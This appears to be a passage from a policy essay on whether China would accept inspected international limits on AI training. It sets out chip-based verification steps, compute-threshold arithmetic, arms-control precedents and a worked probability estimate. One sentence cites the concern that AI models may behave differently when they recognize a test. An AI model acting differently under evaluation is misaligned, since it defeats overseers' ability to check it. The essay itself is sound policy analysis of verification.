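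Beijing bases its view of itself as a responsible power mainly on voluntary restraint. It has kept its no-first-use pledge for more than sixty years, and for decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements on AI going back to 2017. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese partners. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring and early warning systems. In September China's AI standards body warned that systems were beginning to improve themselves and that their development might outpace human control.

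Some of these statements go further than anything the current American government says about AI, but none of them offers to let foreigners check anything. The strongest evidence against the view that China restrains itself on principle is its refusal to declare a moratorium on producing bomb material. Nobody would check compliance, and China doesn't seem to be producing any such material at the moment, so a government that restrained itself on principle would have found the promise easy to make.

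The conditional reading fits the most cases, partly because it is the most flexible of the three. Of the other two, bad faith, or at least indifference, explains the missile exports well, and voluntary restraint does the same for China's nuclear force before the recent buildup.

### What AI inspectors would check

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI can't be inspected at all. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and they say that chip time, trained models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They are right that no inspector could judge a model by looking at the computers it runs on. Most verification proposals instead start with the hardware, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips. Stricter export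 controls, the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, also depend on knowing where the chips are.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe most of the steps. For a limit on the size of training runs, checking would work roughly like this:

1. Each country declares its data centers and the chips in them.
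2. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave.
3. Each data center keeps a record of what its chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
4. They add up the chip-hours. If too few are unexplained to allow a forbidden training run, the site passes.
5. Intelligence agencies, satellites and whistleblowers look for sites that nobody declared.

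Countries could start on the second step now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but invasive. It also describes a new, less invasive method, in which trusted servers time how long a chip takes to respond to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby.

The third and fourth steps need more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that chips that can meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Baker and colleagues expect that methods built into chips could be evaded until engineers make substantial progress.

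The verification methods that are ready soonest are also the most politically awkward for an agreement with China. Interviews and whistleblower programs need little new technology, but they rely on Chinese engineers to report on their own government to foreigners. Methods built into chips would be less intrusive, but each side would have to trust the other's hardware. Beijing would have reason to suspect an American chip that reports its location, as Washington would a Chinese one.

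Hidden sites are the biggest problem for verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding them is the first part to fail as the forbidden activity gets smaller. Satellites reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

What a site of that size could do depends on the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Assume that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is about half of an H100's top speed in low-precision arithmetic. The time needed to reach the limit is then

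time = limit / (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

| Chips | Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Limit of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

With the low limit, a site barely visible from space could break the agreement in little more than a day. This is why Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. With the high limit, a cheater would need a very large site or years. Several hidden sites working together would shorten the time, so the second column is somewhat optimistic.

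A high limit on computing power would mostly require inspections of large, declared data centers, similar to the routine inspections China already accepts in its chemical industry. A low limit would require inspectors to search for small, undeclared sites anywhere in the country. In the test ban and biological weapons talks, China worked to make inspections based on suspicion harder to start.

### Chemical plants or warheads

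Civilian data centers resemble chemical plants in that they mostly belong to companies, do legitimate work and contain trade secrets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models data center audits on the chemical weapons inspectorate. The inspectorate's managed access rules would suit a cloud company about as well as a drug company. Chinese companies and ministries have more than 25 years of experience receiving its inspectors.

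Controlling AI would differ from controlling chemical weapons in some ways. Chemical inspectors can test a sample for a forbidden substance, but an inspector looking at racks of AI chips sees the same thing whether they are forecasting the weather or training a weapon's software. Chemical weapons also have limited military use, and few governments think of AI that way. Chemical inspectors visit only a small share of China's plants each year, which is tolerable when a single plant is unlikely to change the balance of power.

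Military models are more like warheads, which even New START didn't track once they came off their missiles. A finished model is a set of numbers called weights, which fit on a few storage drives that an army could keep in any secure building. Weights would be even harder to track than warheads because copying them leaves the original in place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator, Jin, who thinks secrecy and fear of cheating kept both countries from signing even a non-binding text.

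Civilian and military AI work can share a building, which complicates verification. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, places AI training clusters between missile silos, which satellites can see and which have no civilian use, and biotechnology, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary industry. A monitor checking one declared training run might learn how quickly a country could mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley worries about a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads the other side to demand more access. Better analysis software makes both the checking and the spying more effective.

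China could reduce this problem by keeping military work in separate data centers and opening only the civilian ones. It did something similar with nuclear safeguards, under which the IAEA may visit only the facilities that China lists. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, suggests China's civilian nuclear sector as a precedent. That precedent would be weak for a binding limit, because China can take facilities and nuclear material off the list by sending a letter.

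The border agreements and the test ban stations may be more useful precedents. Under the border agreements, China shares military figures that the parties keep confidential, which suggests it might privately share chip counts that it would never publish. The test ban stations, which Chinese institutions run and which send data abroad, could be a model for power meters and other sensors in data centers. But China took twenty years to get the first station certified, and AI is changing too quickly for a delay that long.

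Uppsala University (2026) proposes an AI inspectorate modeled on the one for chemical weapons, except that unusual patterns in data about computing would trigger an inspection automatically. This would avoid the need for one government to accuse another, which has left the chemical convention's challenge inspections unused. The automatic trigger would also remove the votes on inspections that China fought for in the test ban talks, so Beijing would probably resist this part of the plan most.

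Chemical inspections are the closest precedent for large civilian training runs, and a fairly encouraging one. For military models, the closest precedent is warheads, where the record is discouraging. Dong, who favors AI verification, thinks even the inspection record of arms control offers "only limited guidance", because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

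### Being behind in chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, attribute about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or less than 6 percent, to China. The true share could be higher, since millions of chips have no clearly identified owner. The gap in models is smaller. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States.

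Being behind on nuclear weapons has made China refuse limits, but being behind on AI could make it accept them, for two reasons. The first is that a limit on AI could be an equal ceiling instead of a freeze. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the United States can put 100 units of computing power into one training run and China can put in 20. A freeze would preserve the American lead of five to one, much as a freeze on warheads would. An equal ceiling of 20 units would remove the American lead in the size of training runs without requiring China to give up anything it can do now. An equal ceiling on warheads would favor China too, but Washington has never offered one.

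The second reason is that falling behind may be more dangerous in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country with a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack can deter one with thousands, so it doesn't need to catch up. If a lead in AI lets a country pull further ahead, the country behind has no similar protection. Daley expects that in this case the country behind might welcome monitoring, while the leader would have little reason to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Washington might then be harder to persuade than Beijing.

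But Beijing may not see things this way. A ceiling on training wouldn't limit how many copies of a model each side can run or how long each copy can work on a problem, so the country with more chips would keep much of its advantage. Inspectors would also see exactly where China is short of chips. China may expect to close the gap without an agreement. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that the shortage is real but that Chinese companies are working around it. Beijing is also unhappy with how a similar bargain turned out. Wu writes that the test ban locked China's weapons program at a low technical level, after the United States had done far more testing.

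Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China would be enthusiastic about a limit, so its enthusiasm would not refute them. A country that is behind gains from slowing the leader whether or not it plans to comply. Beijing's response to inspections at home would show whether it meant to comply, because a government that planned to cheat would want a limit without inspectors.

### How far the record moves an estimate

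A calculation with invented figures shows how much can be inferred from the record. Suppose someone who knows nothing about China's arms control record thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China would accept inspected limits on AI if the terms were equal. They then learn about the chemical weapons inspections and China's refusal of warhead caps.

Each fact's value as evidence depends on how much more or less likely it would be if China were willing to accept such AI limits than if it were unwilling.

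- Chemical inspections. Say a willing China would be 90 percent likely to accept them and an unwilling one 60 percent. The odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, rise by a factor of 90/60 to 0.64. That is a probability of 39 percent.
- Refusal of warhead caps. Say a willing China would be 80 percent likely to refuse and an unwilling one 95 percent. The odds fall by a factor of 80/95 to 0.54, a probability of 35 percent.

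Together, one of the most encouraging facts in the record and one of the most discouraging have moved the estimate by five percentage points. They partly cancel out, but neither would have moved it very far alone, because most of what China has done is what a government would do whether or not it was open to AI inspections. Joining the chemical convention gave China Japanese help with abandoned weapons and protected its chemical trade, which were good reasons to join even for a government determined to keep foreigners out of its data centers. And a government quite open to AI inspections would still have had good reasons to refuse a cap on a nuclear force much smaller than America's.

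The result also depends heavily on the initial estimate. Someone who started at 10 percent would end at 12, and someone who started at 60 would end at 65. This helps explain why people who know the same history still disagree about China and AI.

The border agreements are probably stronger evidence. If a willing China would have been 50 percent likely to accept them and an unwilling one 30 percent, they would raise the estimated chance that China is willing from 35 to 47 percent. But this overstates their effect, because the calculation treats each fact as independent. China may have accepted both chemical and border inspections because neither exposed its nuclear forces, in which case the border inspections add less evidence than the chemical ones. The figures are also guesses, and a reader who thinks an unwilling China would have been just as likely to accept the border limits has no reason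 to raise the estimate.
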